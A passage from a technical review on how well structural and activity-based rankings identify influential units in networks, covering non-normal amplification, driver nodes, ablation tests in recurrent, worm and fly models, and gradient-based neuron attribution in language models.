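Eigenvalues describe a network's long-run behavior and can be misleading about its early response. In the three-unit chain all eigenvalues are zero, but a pulse of 1 in unit 1 becomes 3 in unit 2 and then 9 in unit 3 before it disappears. If each unit also feeds itself with weight 0.5, every eigenvalue becomes 0.5. A pulse of 1 in unit 3 then halves at each step, but the same pulse in unit 1 grows to 13.5 in unit 3 after three steps and stays there for one more step before shrinking.

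This temporary growth is called non-normal amplification. If W is symmetric, its eigenvectors are orthogonal, so no disturbance can grow in overall size when every mode decays. Its left and right eigenvectors are also the same, so the units that most influence a mode are also the most active in it. In a non-normal matrix, the two groups can be entirely different. Someone who recorded the chain's activity would notice unit 3, although unit 1 set off the response.

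*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) identifies asymmetric interactions as the simplest source of non-normality. Nearly all trained recurrent networks have asymmetric weights, but asymmetry alone does not guarantee much amplification. In *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks*, Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner (2012) calculated how much amplification to expect from non-normality in large random networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, separately from the amplification that occurs when modes decay so slowly that input accumulates. They found that random wiring gave very little non-normal amplification if the network had to stay fast. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) likewise finds amplification in randomly connected networks only within a narrow range close to instability.

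Strong amplification therefore needs structure, and the structure may be hard to see in the links. Consider one excitatory unit E and one inhibitory unit I:

E(t+1) = 5 E(t) − 5 I(t)
I(t+1) = 5 E(t) − 5 I(t)

Raising E by 1 raises both units by 5 at the next step, after which the activity vanishes. Raising both by 1 has no effect, while raising E by 1 and lowering I by 1 raises both by 10 at the next step. The network's feedforward chain runs from one pattern of activity (the difference between the units) to another (their sum). Both units have the same summed absolute weight, and no ranking of the two could describe what drives the network.

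### When the number of links is a good guide

Degree works best when the wiring is random apart from the units' differing tendencies to send and receive links. Suppose the weight from unit j to unit i is roughly pᵢqⱼ, where pᵢ is how strongly i receives and qⱼ how strongly j sends. R then has a simple form, and the influence of unit j is

cⱼ + qⱼ · (c′p) / (1 − q′p)

Only cⱼ and qⱼ vary between units. If the output gives all units equal weight and every p and q is positive, ranking units by influence is the same as ranking them by qⱼ, which is proportional to summed outgoing weight. Klemm and colleagues give the corresponding result for unweighted links, which is that the degrees form the leading eigenvector when the wiring is averaged over all networks with the same degrees.

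This agreement is less useful in homogeneous random wiring, where all units also have about the same number of links, because there are hardly any differences to rank. In one of Klemm and colleagues' small test networks, every node has three links. Degree and dynamical influence both rank all of its nodes equally, and the slight differences that remain follow betweenness centrality, the number of shortest paths that run through a node.

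Hubs create real differences in degree, but what they connect to also matters. In another of these small networks, the node that spreads an epidemic best has fewer links than the most connected nodes, but its links lead to them.

Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, studied the matter through removal. They asked how much the largest eigenvalue falls when a node disappears, and for large networks they derived the approximation

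relative fall in λ = wₖvₖ / (w′v)

As in the ablation formula, a node's importance is calculated by multiplying a factor for what it sets off by a factor for how strongly it responds. This measure was applied to two constructed networks of 2,000 nodes with the same distribution of degrees. Where hubs tended to link to other hubs, importance rose roughly with degree. Where hubs tended to link to sparsely connected nodes, some of those nodes were about as important as the hubs because they connected the hubs to one another. In the email network of Kiel University, with more than 64,000 addresses, many poorly connected nodes were far more important than some of the best connected ones.

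The approximation has limits. *Dynamical importance and network perturbations* (2024), which derives a version of it for links, assumes that every node can reach every other, which is not true in a feedforward network. It also assumes that a removal barely changes the eigenvectors, but a network with one dominant hub violates this assumption. For a similar reason, Restrepo and colleagues had to compute the effect of removing one node in the email network directly.

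Studies disagree about whether eigenvectors or degree choose better nodes to remove. Restrepo and colleagues reduced the largest eigenvalue much faster by removing nodes according to their eigenvector-based score than according to degree. Klemm and colleagues simulated vaccination by removing nodes before an epidemic, and found that choosing nodes by degree or betweenness limited outbreaks better than choosing them by dynamical influence, which is also an eigenvector score. In networks without link directions, the two eigenvector scores rank nodes in the same order, so the difference must come from the procedure or the outcome measured. Restrepo and colleagues recalculated the scores after each removal, while Klemm and colleagues removed all nodes above a cutoff. Nodes with high eigenvector scores tend to cluster, and removing some of a cluster makes the rest matter less. A ranking computed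 only once would miss this change.

### Modules and the units between them

In a network made of modules, a unit can be important because it connects separate modules. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) found this in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, using an economic model where people choose how much effort to make and make more when their contacts do. The model's equilibrium uses the same sum over paths as R. The score for finding the key player, whose removal lowers total effort the most, is the same as the ablation formula when links are symmetric and inputs are equal. The paper stresses that the most active player is not necessarily the key player.

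Their example has one player who bridges two groups of five, with everyone inside a group linked to everyone else. Suppose that the bridge has two links into each group, that each player receives an input of 1 and that the output is the total activity. The formula then gives these values for the bridge and for one of the four players linked to it:

| Weight of each link | Player | Links | Influence | Drop in output if removed |
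|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bridge | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 |
| 0.1 | Neighbour | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 |
| 0.2 | Bridge | 4 | 8.33 | 41.7 |
| 0.2 | Neighbour | 5 | 9.17 | 40.3 |

The neighbour has more links and more influence than the bridge, whether the links are weak or strong. Removing the neighbour also does more damage when the links are weak, but removing the bridge does more when they are stronger. This is because much of the neighbour's influence is activity that circulates within its own group and returns to it, and dividing by Rᵢᵢ removes this part. Doubling all the weights changes which removal does the most damage but leaves every ranking by degree or summed weight the same.

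Influence is also harder to judge in directed networks, because a module can send many links and receive few. *Analysis of relative influence of nodes in directed networks* (2009) finds that the nodes with the most influence over a whole network are generally not the ones that look important locally. A unit with modest connections in a module that drives the others can have more influence than the hub of a module that only receives input.

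### When directions matter more than units

The pair of units E and I is a small case of low-rank connectivity. Its weight matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a column and a row:

W = m n′

The network's recurrent input always points along m, and its size depends on the activity only through n′h. Unit i influences n′h in proportion to nᵢ, so one can rank the units by the size of nᵢ, but this ranking ignores signs. If the top ten units have five positive and five negative entries of similar size, raising the activity of all ten equally barely changes n′h, while a small coordinated change across hundreds of low-ranked units can have a large effect on the network.

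Trained networks rarely have low-rank weights, but they may behave as if they did. In Krause and colleagues' networks, more than 95 percent of the variance in activity lay within ten dimensions, while the weight matrix spread over nearly all 100. Ranking the matrix's components by size was a poor way to find the ones the networks used. Krause and colleagues counted performance as restored once the error fell to four times that of the full network. Reaching that level took the 88 largest components in the example network for a decision task and the 86 largest in the one for producing sine waves.

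They then ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. At a state that the network visits, they removed one direction a from the weights,

Ŵ = W − a (a′W)

and measured how far the network's next state moved. The direction with the largest effect at a given state is simply that of the recurrent input the network receives there. Combining these directions over many states gave an ordering of which the first 15 sufficed for the decision task and the first 29 for the sine waves. When the researchers used randomly chosen states instead of ones the network visits, the same number of directions performed much worse. Large weights that the network's activity never excites contribute nothing, for the same reason that a strongly connected but silent neuron does not.

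The remaining directions may still matter, however. Krause and colleagues tested their networks on the tasks they were trained for. Hawes and Nolan also changed the conditions, and found that their track-running agents depended on components whose singular values look negligibly small. The two largest singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest, and their components carried the agent's estimate of its position. At familiar speeds, the agent could collect more than 75 percent of its rewards with just the five largest components, but it needed at least 224 to collect more than 99 percent. When the researchers halved the speed, the agent earned no reward on trials without a cue, even with 128 components.

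The weak components corrected errors in the position estimate. After a sudden change of speed, the estimate was wrong for one step and right at the next, but with only the two largest components left, it did not recover. No single weak component was responsible for this correction. Cutting the self-feedback of either of the two largest components removed all reward on uncued trials, whereas cutting that of any component from the fourth onwards changed nothing. However, removing the input from the weak components to one of the large ones quickly brought the reward to zero. A ranking of separate components would have missed this influence because it was spread thinly across the weak ones.

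### Are hubs the units that control a network?

In control theory, a network is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, looked for the smallest set of nodes that need their own input signals to make a network controllable. They found that these "driver nodes" tend not to be hubs. This is the best-known result from control theory about network wiring, and it seems to contradict the evidence in favour of hubs.

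A hub that feeds three other nodes passes the same signal to all three, so they rise and fall together in fixed proportions. To set them independently, one has to control the hub and two of the three. A chain needs a signal only at its first node. To find which nodes need their own signal in any network, one selects as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. This means that at most one of a hub's outgoing links can be selected, even if it has a hundred. The nodes that no selected link points to are the driver nodes.

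In both types of random network that Liu, Slotine and Barabási simulated, the third of nodes with the fewest links contained a significantly larger share of driver nodes, the nodes that must receive signals to control the network, than the third with the most links. They also found that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links each node has, called its degree. This relationship is only approximate. In the worm *C. elegans*, 16.5 percent of the 297 neurons are driver nodes, compared with 9.8 percent after the researchers shuffled the links while keeping every degree the same. Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza (2019), in *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence*, found that for some lists of degrees, the number of driver nodes can vary widely. *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree* (2014)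 attributes the number in random networks to nodes with at most two incoming or at most two outgoing links, rather than to hubs.

This does not make hubs less influential. A driver node is one that the others cannot steer separately, and it may have no outgoing links, like the nodes around the hub in the example. The Barabási laboratory's page *controlling networks* summarises a later result that a node's chance of being a driver falls with the number of its incoming links and does not depend on its outgoing ones. Influence, by contrast, depends on where the outgoing links lead. Modules also matter for influence, but Pósfai, Liu and colleagues (2013) found in *Effect of correlations on network controllability* that modularity had no discernible effect on how many driver nodes a network needs.

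Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accept the mathematics of this analysis but reject one of its assumptions. The model assumes that a node keeps its value forever when nothing acts on it, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real nodes usually return to rest, each at its own rate, which has the same effect as a self-link. When every node has a self-link, the matching rule leaves no node unmatched, so a single signal can control the network whatever the nodes' degrees, though it may have to enter at several nodes so that every other node lies downstream of one of them. Cowan and colleagues take this as a sign that asking whether a network is controllable is the wrong question, and that it matters more whether the network is almost uncontrollable. They do not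 regard the result as a practical method of control.

Their objection holds only if the decay rates differ. The review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that giving every node an identical self-link leaves controllability unchanged. Many artificial recurrent networks, including those of Krause and colleagues, use one decay rate for all neurons, so the objection does not apply to them. But a fully connected network has so many links that the matching rule leaves no node unmatched. Any single neuron can then serve as the only driver, so the method is useless for ranking neurons in such a network.

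The finding that driver nodes tend not to be hubs also depends on the assumption that a hub sends the same signal along all its links. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) instead lets each node send a different signal along each outgoing link, and driver nodes then tend to be hubs with many outgoing links. The original assumption suits artificial neurons better because each one passes the same activation to all its targets.

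Sale, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes*, studied how well different nodes control a network. They modelled the brains of 70 people as linear networks of 68, 114 or 219 regions, with links estimated from brain scans, and chose one to five regions to receive input. They ranked regions by summed link weight and by cycle participation, which counts how often a region takes part in loops of connections that persist as the minimum strength for including a link varies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71 at 114 regions, but only four regions were in the top 15 of both.

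The average energy needed to reach an arbitrary state differed by only about 0.2 percent between the two choices. This is weak evidence for either ranking, because at the finest scale almost any choice of regions gave nearly the same energy. The method may contribute to this similarity. With so few inputs, most directions are almost impossible to reach, and the adjustment the researchers made to keep the calculation stable limits how much those directions can add to the average. They report that the effect persisted when they varied the adjustment.

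The differences were clearer in the directions that the inputs could reach. Regions chosen by cycle participation spread control more evenly, with an effective rank close to one dimension higher. The researchers then removed the 5, 10 or 15 strongest hubs and chose new input regions from those left. Effective rank fell by 0.24 to 0.32 dimensions when regions were chosen by summed weight, but did not fall when they were chosen by cycle participation. Energy rose equally for both methods.

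Which ranking was better depended on the target state. In the coarsest model, using the cycle-based regions took 10 percent less energy to reach a state of activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain, but 8.8 percent more to reach one in the association areas. Each ranking did best for targets near the regions it had selected. In the linear theory, a different target is a different readout c, and changing c changes (c′R)ᵢ even if every weight stays the same.

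Brain scans of this kind cannot show the direction of a connection, so Sale and colleagues had to use symmetric connections. With a symmetric matrix, non-normal amplification is impossible, and the units that most influence each mode are also the ones that respond most in it. Many connections in a real brain run mainly one way, so the ranking of regions there could be quite different.

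## What happens when rankings are tested in recurrent networks?

Theory predicts that a neuron's influence in a recurrent network depends on the network's state and on which output is of interest. Experiments can measure how much this reduces a ranking's reliability, usually by silencing or rescaling a group of top-ranked neurons while the network does its task.

### Eight neurons that move a stopping point

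Hawes and Nolan ran such tests in the network they trained to stop at a reward. It has 512 ReLU neurons, and the virtual track is 200 units long, with the reward zone between 95 and 105. They ranked the neurons by several scores, including these:

- Location correlation: how closely a neuron's activity follows the agent's position on the way to the reward zone.
- Principal component loading: principal component analysis finds the direction in which the network's activity varies most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A neuron's loading is its weight in one of these directions. The first two components together trace a loop that reveals the agent's position.
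- Displacement score: how far the most likely stopping point moves when the neuron is silent.

Location correlation and loading need only recorded activity, while the displacement score is a form of single ablation. To keep random speeds and the agent's own choices from adding noise, Hawes and Nolan fed the network a fixed sequence of inputs at constant speed. They also cut only the ablated neuron's output to the recurrent network and left its connections to the output layers in place. The decision therefore lost no direct input, so any shift in the stopping point had to come from a change in the network's later activity.

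When Hawes and Nolan chose neurons by displacement score, silencing or rescaling fewer than 2 percent of them, for example eight of the 512, was enough to shift the stopping point predictably. When they chose neurons by loading alone, they needed larger groups. In a stricter comparison, they split the 16 neurons with the highest location correlation into eight with higher and eight with lower displacement scores, and silenced each half. They did the same with the ten neurons that load most on the second component. They conclude that neurons with similar activity profiles or similar loadings can differ markedly in their effects on behaviour.

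The comparison favours the displacement score, because the score and the test measure the same behaviour. Still, single ablation was a good way to find a group of neurons in this network, which was not guaranteed. The score came from silencing one neuron at a time under artificial inputs, while the test changed several neurons at once on ordinary trials. A list built from single ablations would have failed if other neurons had compensated for each loss, or if the effects had cancelled as they did in the Space Invaders network.

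The location signal does steer the agent. Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at fixed values while the agent moved. With values that normally occur far from the reward, the agent never stopped on the track. With values from the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. So the signal has a causal role, but the neurons that show it most clearly are not necessarily the ones that control it. The same was true of the three-unit chain in the previous section.

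Ranking whole directions of activity by how much variance they explain is no more reliable. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding it at zero cut the reward on uncued trials by 93 percent. The third component seemed unimportant until the researchers changed the distribution of speeds. To collect more than 99 percent of its rewards, the agent needed the first 15 components at familiar speeds and more than 35 at new ones.

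Holding a component at zero could do harm just by forcing the network into a state it never normally enters, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Hawes and Nolan checked for this with the sixth component. The activity stayed close to its usual path, and individual neurons stayed within their usual range. By contrast, multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far from that path and left the agent with 12.8 percent of its reward.

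### Why a quiet neuron can contribute a lot

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues investigated why a neuron's activity and effect diverge. They calculated a Shapley value for every time step rather than one for the whole run, which gave each neuron a contribution curve that they could compare directly with its activity.

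They started with 30 sine waves as inputs to a single neuron. If the neuron only adds its inputs, each wave's contribution to the output is the wave itself. If it then doubles the sum, each contribution doubles in size but keeps its shape. Most artificial neurons also apply a nonlinear function. When the neuron applied tanh, which flattens large sums towards 1 or −1, the contributions also changed shape.

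A case with two inputs shows why. Suppose one input stays at 0.5. If the other input is 0, the output is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, and the first input contributes all of it. If the other input rises to 2, the first input adds 0.46 when restored before the other but only 0.02 when restored after it, so its Shapley value falls to 0.24. The value falls even though the first input's activity is unchanged, because the other input alone now brings the output close to its maximum of 1.

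The researchers then tested an echo state network, a recurrent network where training changes only the output weights. It learned to continue a chaotic time series. Each node's contribution to the output differed starkly from its activity, although the researchers had expected the contribution to be a distorted version of the activity, with activity still a good guide. Node 32, for example, had an almost flat activity curve but a large contribution.

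A large output weight could explain the size of that contribution without a nonlinear function, but it couldn't explain a change of shape. The task may also exaggerate the gap, because tiny differences grow quickly in a chaotic series. Once the network runs on its own, removing even a nearly silent node can greatly change the later output. The contributions add up to the output, which the researchers take as a sign that the method divided it correctly. However, they would add up for any single order of restoring the nodes, so this doesn't show whether the researchers sampled enough orders.

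### Neurons that matter only for a moment

A score that averages over time can underrate a neuron that the network needs only briefly. Suppose neuron A keeps an item in memory and has an influence of 0.5 at each of 100 steps, while neuron B switches the memory to a new item and has an influence of 10 at two steps and none at the others. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so A ranks first, although B has 20 times as much influence during the switch. If the switch occurs in only one trial out of ten, B's average over all trials falls to 0.02.

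If the test includes trials with a switch and the researcher scores them separately, silencing B for the whole trial would show that the network needs B, but not when. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore silences neurons only within limited time windows and identifies the ones critical to the task. It combines these tests with a linear approximation of the network along the path its state actually takes. At each step, the Jacobian gives the effective connections, meaning the weights as they operate in the network's current state, so researchers can track how these connections change during a trial.

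One test of the method used a ring attractor, a network whose neurons form a ring and store a value, such as a compass heading, as the position of a bump of activity. The researchers knew the circuit in advance, and the method recovered it for bumps that stood still, travelled or jumped. The travelling bump shows clearly what averaging over time loses. In a perfectly symmetric ring, a bump moving at a steady speed gives every neuron the same average activity and the same average influence, so a ranking by either would place all neurons equally. At any given moment, however, the neurons near the bump matter much more than those on the opposite side.

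In a second test, the network had to infer the hidden state of a random process from the process's outputs, and the circuits that the method found did this as well as the full network. The researchers then applied the method to networks that had to store a value and switch it according to context. Each neuron in these networks was either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. The circuit that held the memory relied mostly on recurrent excitation, and inhibitory neurons contributed during switches. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while the effective connections of a separate gating circuit changed.

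The 2026 version, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, reports that the method is more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. It also applies the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. In these networks, it finds that VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cell in the cortex, take part in processing unexpected stimuli. They contribute at specific times, and static analyses missed these contributions.

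A long window blurs the timing, but even a very short one may give the network time to recover. Hawes and Nolan's network, for instance, corrected an error in its position estimate within one step. The linear approximation is reliable for small changes, but ablation is often a large one. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is better evidence than either alone.

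*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) gives another example of neurons that start a switch. It describes networks trained to imitate a process that jumps at random between hidden states. Their activity stays in one region and occasionally crosses to another. Suppressing a small set of "kick-neurons" stopped the crossings, and so did suppressing the noisy input these neurons receive from other populations. When the researchers manipulated neurons outside those populations, the network kept switching. Amplifying the kick-neurons sent the activity past the region where it normally ends up. All runs started from the same states and used the same random noise, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the result.

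Krause and colleagues ranked directions in a network's weights, which they call operative dimensions, by their effect on the network's next step. Timing complicates this ranking too. A fairly short list of these directions was enough for each task, but adding only the first few often made performance worse. The highest-ranked directions mostly act late in a trial, and without some lower-ranked ones, the network goes wrong early and never reaches the states where the top ones are useful.

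Even for a single network and task, the number of important directions also depends on which side of the weight matrix one ranks. The 15 directions that were enough for the decision task and the 29 for the sine waves are directions in which the recurrent input pushes the activity. When the ranking instead used the directions of activity to which the weights respond, it took 27 for the decision task and 41 for the sine waves.

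Rankings of directions can still pass a demanding test of sufficiency. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a navigating agent typically needed about 250 steps from a fresh start, but about 50 when given the internal state of an agent that had already found the solution. The researchers then kept only the top directions of that state, ranked by canonical correlation (a method that looks for shared patterns in two sets of data), and randomised the rest. The agent still needed about 50 steps. The researchers call the other directions causally irrelevant for this task. That claim should not be extended to other conditions, given the results when speed changed in Hawes and Nolan's network.

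### A worm model in which similar neurons have different effects

Networks built on the measured wiring of an animal are a harder test, because their structure did not come from training on a simple task. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 core neurons that help the worm choose between crawling forward and reversing. Another 112 neurons feed into them. The activity xᵢ of each core neuron follows

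τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ReLU(xⱼ)

The function f gives each neuron two stable states, one low and one high. W represents the gap junctions, direct electrical contacts that pull two neurons towards the same activity, and A represents the chemical synapses, which can excite or inhibit. The constant τ sets the speed of the model, and β sets the strength of the gap junctions.

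The wiring diagram supplies only the strengths of the gap junctions and which synapses exist. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and strengths of the synapses from 22 recordings of brain activity. They assumed that the core neurons never affect the 112 input neurons, whose activity they replayed from the recordings. They left out two classes of neuron with strong links to locomotion because the recordings did not include them.

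In both the recordings and the model, the forward neurons rise and fall together, and so do the reversal neurons, so a ranking by activity could hardly separate the members of either group. Cutting all the connections of one class of neuron at a time did separate them. Among the forward neurons, disconnecting the RIB pair had the largest effect. It halved the time the model spent moving forward, from 46 to 23 percent, and raised the time it spent paused from 13 to 44 percent. Among the reversal neurons, disconnecting the AIB pair had the largest effect. It made the average reversal about 64 percent shorter and the average forward run about 27 percent longer.

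Disconnecting the two AIB neurons changed the model's behaviour more than disconnecting the six AVA, AVE and AVD neurons, even though the AVA neurons are regarded as the command cells for reversal. In living worms, the two operations suppress reversals by similar amounts. The model is therefore consistent with the animal results in that AIB is unusually important, but it does not reproduce the drop in how often worms reverse after losing AIB.

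Gap junctions explain why neurons with such different effects have similar activity. When Morrison and Young removed the gap junctions, the forward neurons still switched between high and low activity, but no longer did so together. When they removed the synapses instead, the neurons stayed synchronized but no longer switched clearly. Similar activity therefore mostly reflects electrical coupling, while a neuron's role in the switching depends on its synapses.

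Morrison and Young also tested a ranking that combined connections and activity. They scored each input neuron by how much it excited or inhibited the forward or reversal group through its synapses just before a switch, then set the top three to zero. The intact model spent 38 percent of the time moving forward and 34 percent reversing.

| Neurons set to zero | Time forward | Time reversing |
|---|---|---|
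| Three strongest exciters of the forward group | 14% | 59% |
| Three strongest exciters of the reversal group | 57% | 17% |
| Three strongest inhibitors of the forward group | similar to the row above | similar to the row above |
| Three strongest inhibitors of the reversal group | no significant change | no significant change |

The ranking worked in three of four cases, but two of the successes are hardly independent, because URYVL and URYDR are in both lists. Morrison and Young infer from the failure that the worm needs active excitation to go forward, whereas either excitation or the removal of forward drive can make it reverse. The shape of f suggests a reason. A neuron that has settled in its low state returns there after a small push, so removing some inhibition may not lift it into the high state. In that situation, even a strong input has little effect. The researchers compared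 the results with the intact model, and removing three random input neurons would have been a useful further control.

Influence in the model does not match influence in the animal very well. When Morrison and Young stimulated the model's core neurons one at a time, forward neurons always inhibited reversal neurons. In a published experiment on real worms, forward neurons sometimes excited reversal neurons. Morrison and Young think the difference may arise because the model lacks paths through neurons outside the core. A score based on direct connections would also leave out these longer paths.

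### Which fly neurons are enough for walking?

Mahdavi and colleagues asked which neurons are sufficient for a behaviour rather than how to rank them. Their walking model, taken from an earlier study, has 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart of a spinal cord. A pulse of current into one neuron that descends from the brain sets off a rhythm in 144 motor neurons. The published reduced circuit keeps these 145 cells and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167.

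They compared this circuit with alternatives on 32 randomly drawn parameter sets not used in their search. The loss below is the average fall in a score for the rhythm.

| Neurons kept | Number | Average loss | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated neuron and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| These and the three interneurons | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| One of the three replaced by its partner | 148 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
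| Number 1167 replaced by number 86 | 148 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| All three and number 86 | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| All three and 73 random neurons | 221 | 0.009 to 0.024 | 32 of 32 |
| 76 random neurons without the three | 221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

An interneuron's partner is the cell of the same type on the other side of the body. Partners usually have nearly mirror-image wiring, so degree or eigenvector centrality would probably rank them close together. Yet none of the three partners could take over. The stimulus enters through a neuron on only one side, so the two sides have different roles here, and a score based on wiring alone does not account for the stimulus.

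Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the neurons prominent in the wiring or the dynamics are not necessarily the ones sufficient for a task. But they did not calculate any centrality ranking to compare with their circuit, so the partner swaps are only indirect evidence for this.

Neuron 86 is hard to rank by how necessary it is. The circuit works without it, but adding it reduces the loss in the worst of the 32 runs from 0.332 to 0.004, and it can perform most of neuron 1167's function. Neuron 1167 is indispensable in the 148-neuron circuit but not in every larger one. In one search run, Mahdavi and colleagues found a 319-neuron set that excluded it and had a loss of only 0.03, though they measured this with less precise calculations. Ranking 1167 by removing it from the small circuit would therefore overstate how much the whole network depends on it.

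They also removed two of the interneurons, 277 and 617, together. This did no more damage than removing either one alone, because the first removal had already destroyed the rhythm. For 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, joint and separate removals had the same effect. Most neurons in the network make no difference to this task, so ranking them against one another is meaningless.

In other fly models, the choice of which neurons to remove sometimes mattered a great deal and sometimes not at all. The largest model simulated the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with 176,422 neurons and about 26 million connections. Removing 62,844 neurons that a search had selected as dispensable caused a loss of 0.0069 in the motor response, while removing the same number at random caused an average loss of 0.727.

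Mahdavi and colleagues then removed almost everything except the sensory inputs and motor outputs, which resulted in a loss of 0.746. Adding back 93 selected neurons lowered the loss to 0.462, while adding back 788 random ones lowered it only to 0.621 in the best of 12 tries. But the 93 neurons count as sufficient only because the researchers allowed a loss of up to 0.5, which is a generous standard.

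A smaller model of 2,488 nerve-cord neurons gave the opposite result. Removing 276 neurons chosen by the search gave a loss of 0.490, compared with 0.502 for 276 chosen at random. This model had no inhibitory neurons, and its response depended almost entirely on how many neurons were left, so no ranking could have done much better than chance.

When the researchers gave the same circuit inhibitory connections and stronger weights, individual neurons began to differ. Removing 5 percent of the inhibitory neurons did 3.5 times as much damage as removing 5 percent of the excitatory ones. But the stimulated and motor neurons alone now reproduced 95 percent of the response, so the search could remove all the others without exceeding the permitted loss. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how much of the response the input and output neurons reproduce by themselves. If they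 reproduce nearly all of it, being able to remove the neurons in between reveals little about those neurons.

The connections in these fly models come from anatomy, but other properties that affect the models' behaviour do not. In the model of the whole nervous system, the researchers inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits from a prediction of its chemical transmitter, chose the overall connection strength and added a constant input to keep the network responsive. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that the walking circuit is also limited as a benchmark, because the earlier study found it with the same simulator and measure of success. Recovering it therefore confirms that the search works, but is not independent evidence that real flies use these three cells to walk.

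## Do neuron rankings hold up in language models?

Ablating every neuron in a language model one at a time takes a great deal of computation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today. Even so, the one with the fewest MLP neurons has 229,376, and ablating each separately on 1,000 prompts would take more than 229 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects of ablation from gradients, which gives a score for every neuron at once.

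### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

The usual method needs pairs of prompts that call for different answers. "The parents", for instance, should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If a neuron has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, swapping in a′ lowers m by roughly

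(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the derivative of m with respect to every activation in the network.

The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate between a and a′, which is badly wrong for a saturated unit. Suppose m = tanh(a), which levels off at 1, with a = 3 and a′ = 0. Swapping in a′ lowers m from 0.995 to 0. But the slope at a = 3 is 0.0099, so the estimated change is 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03. The neuron would rank near the bottom although the behaviour depends on it almost entirely. Using the slope at a′ instead gives an estimate of 3, about three times the true change.

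Integrated gradients, the standard remedy, replaces the single slope with the average slope as the activation moves from a′ to a. Here the average is 0.332, and 3 × 0.332 gives the correct 0.995. In practice researchers average over only a few points, so some error remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten points, which would give an estimate of 0.85 in this example. Li and Subramani used five, and gradually moved the whole prompt from one version to the other instead of moving the activation.

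If only one neuron's activation moves, the exact integral equals the effect of swapping that activation alone. Even with enough points for a perfect estimate, the method would therefore reproduce the single-ablation result and still miss neurons that compensate for one another.

A newer method, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one backward pass. It changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Many language models use the function SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. At z = −1.28 this curve is flat, so the ordinary gradient is zero even though the output is −0.28. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant, here 0.218, and uses it as the slope. Multiplying this slope by z gives −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, the actual output.

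RelP also treats attention patterns and the normalisation divisor as constants, so its scores leave out a neuron's effect on which tokens an attention head attends to and on how strongly the model scales its logits. Entropy neurons, which work mainly through that scaling, should score close to zero.

### How many neurons does one behaviour need?

Arora and colleagues tested both methods on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They used four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with the first noun, not the nearest one. For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, then tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 new pairs.

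They kept the top neurons and fixed all the others at their mean activation. The result, which they call faithfulness, is

(m with only the top neurons − m with none) / (m of the intact model − m with none)

A value of 1 means that the top neurons are sufficient for the full preference for the right verb. The reverse test removed only the top neurons, which should make the same ratio fall to 0. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, while integrated gradients needed more neurons.

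So the ranking found a very small group of neurons that was both sufficient and necessary for this behaviour. But the attention heads kept working throughout, and the other neurons still supplied their average output. The 200 neurons can choose between singular and plural in an otherwise working model, but they could not produce a sentence by themselves. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at two positions in the prompt as two units.

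When the researchers ranked the coordinates of the vector that each MLP block adds to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units as when they ranked neurons. They attribute this to the special status that the nonlinear function gives individual neurons.

They also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many researchers prefer these features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Neurons gave somewhat larger circuits than features when both were ranked by integrated gradients. The difference disappeared with RelP, so part of the features' apparent advantage came from scoring neurons poorly.

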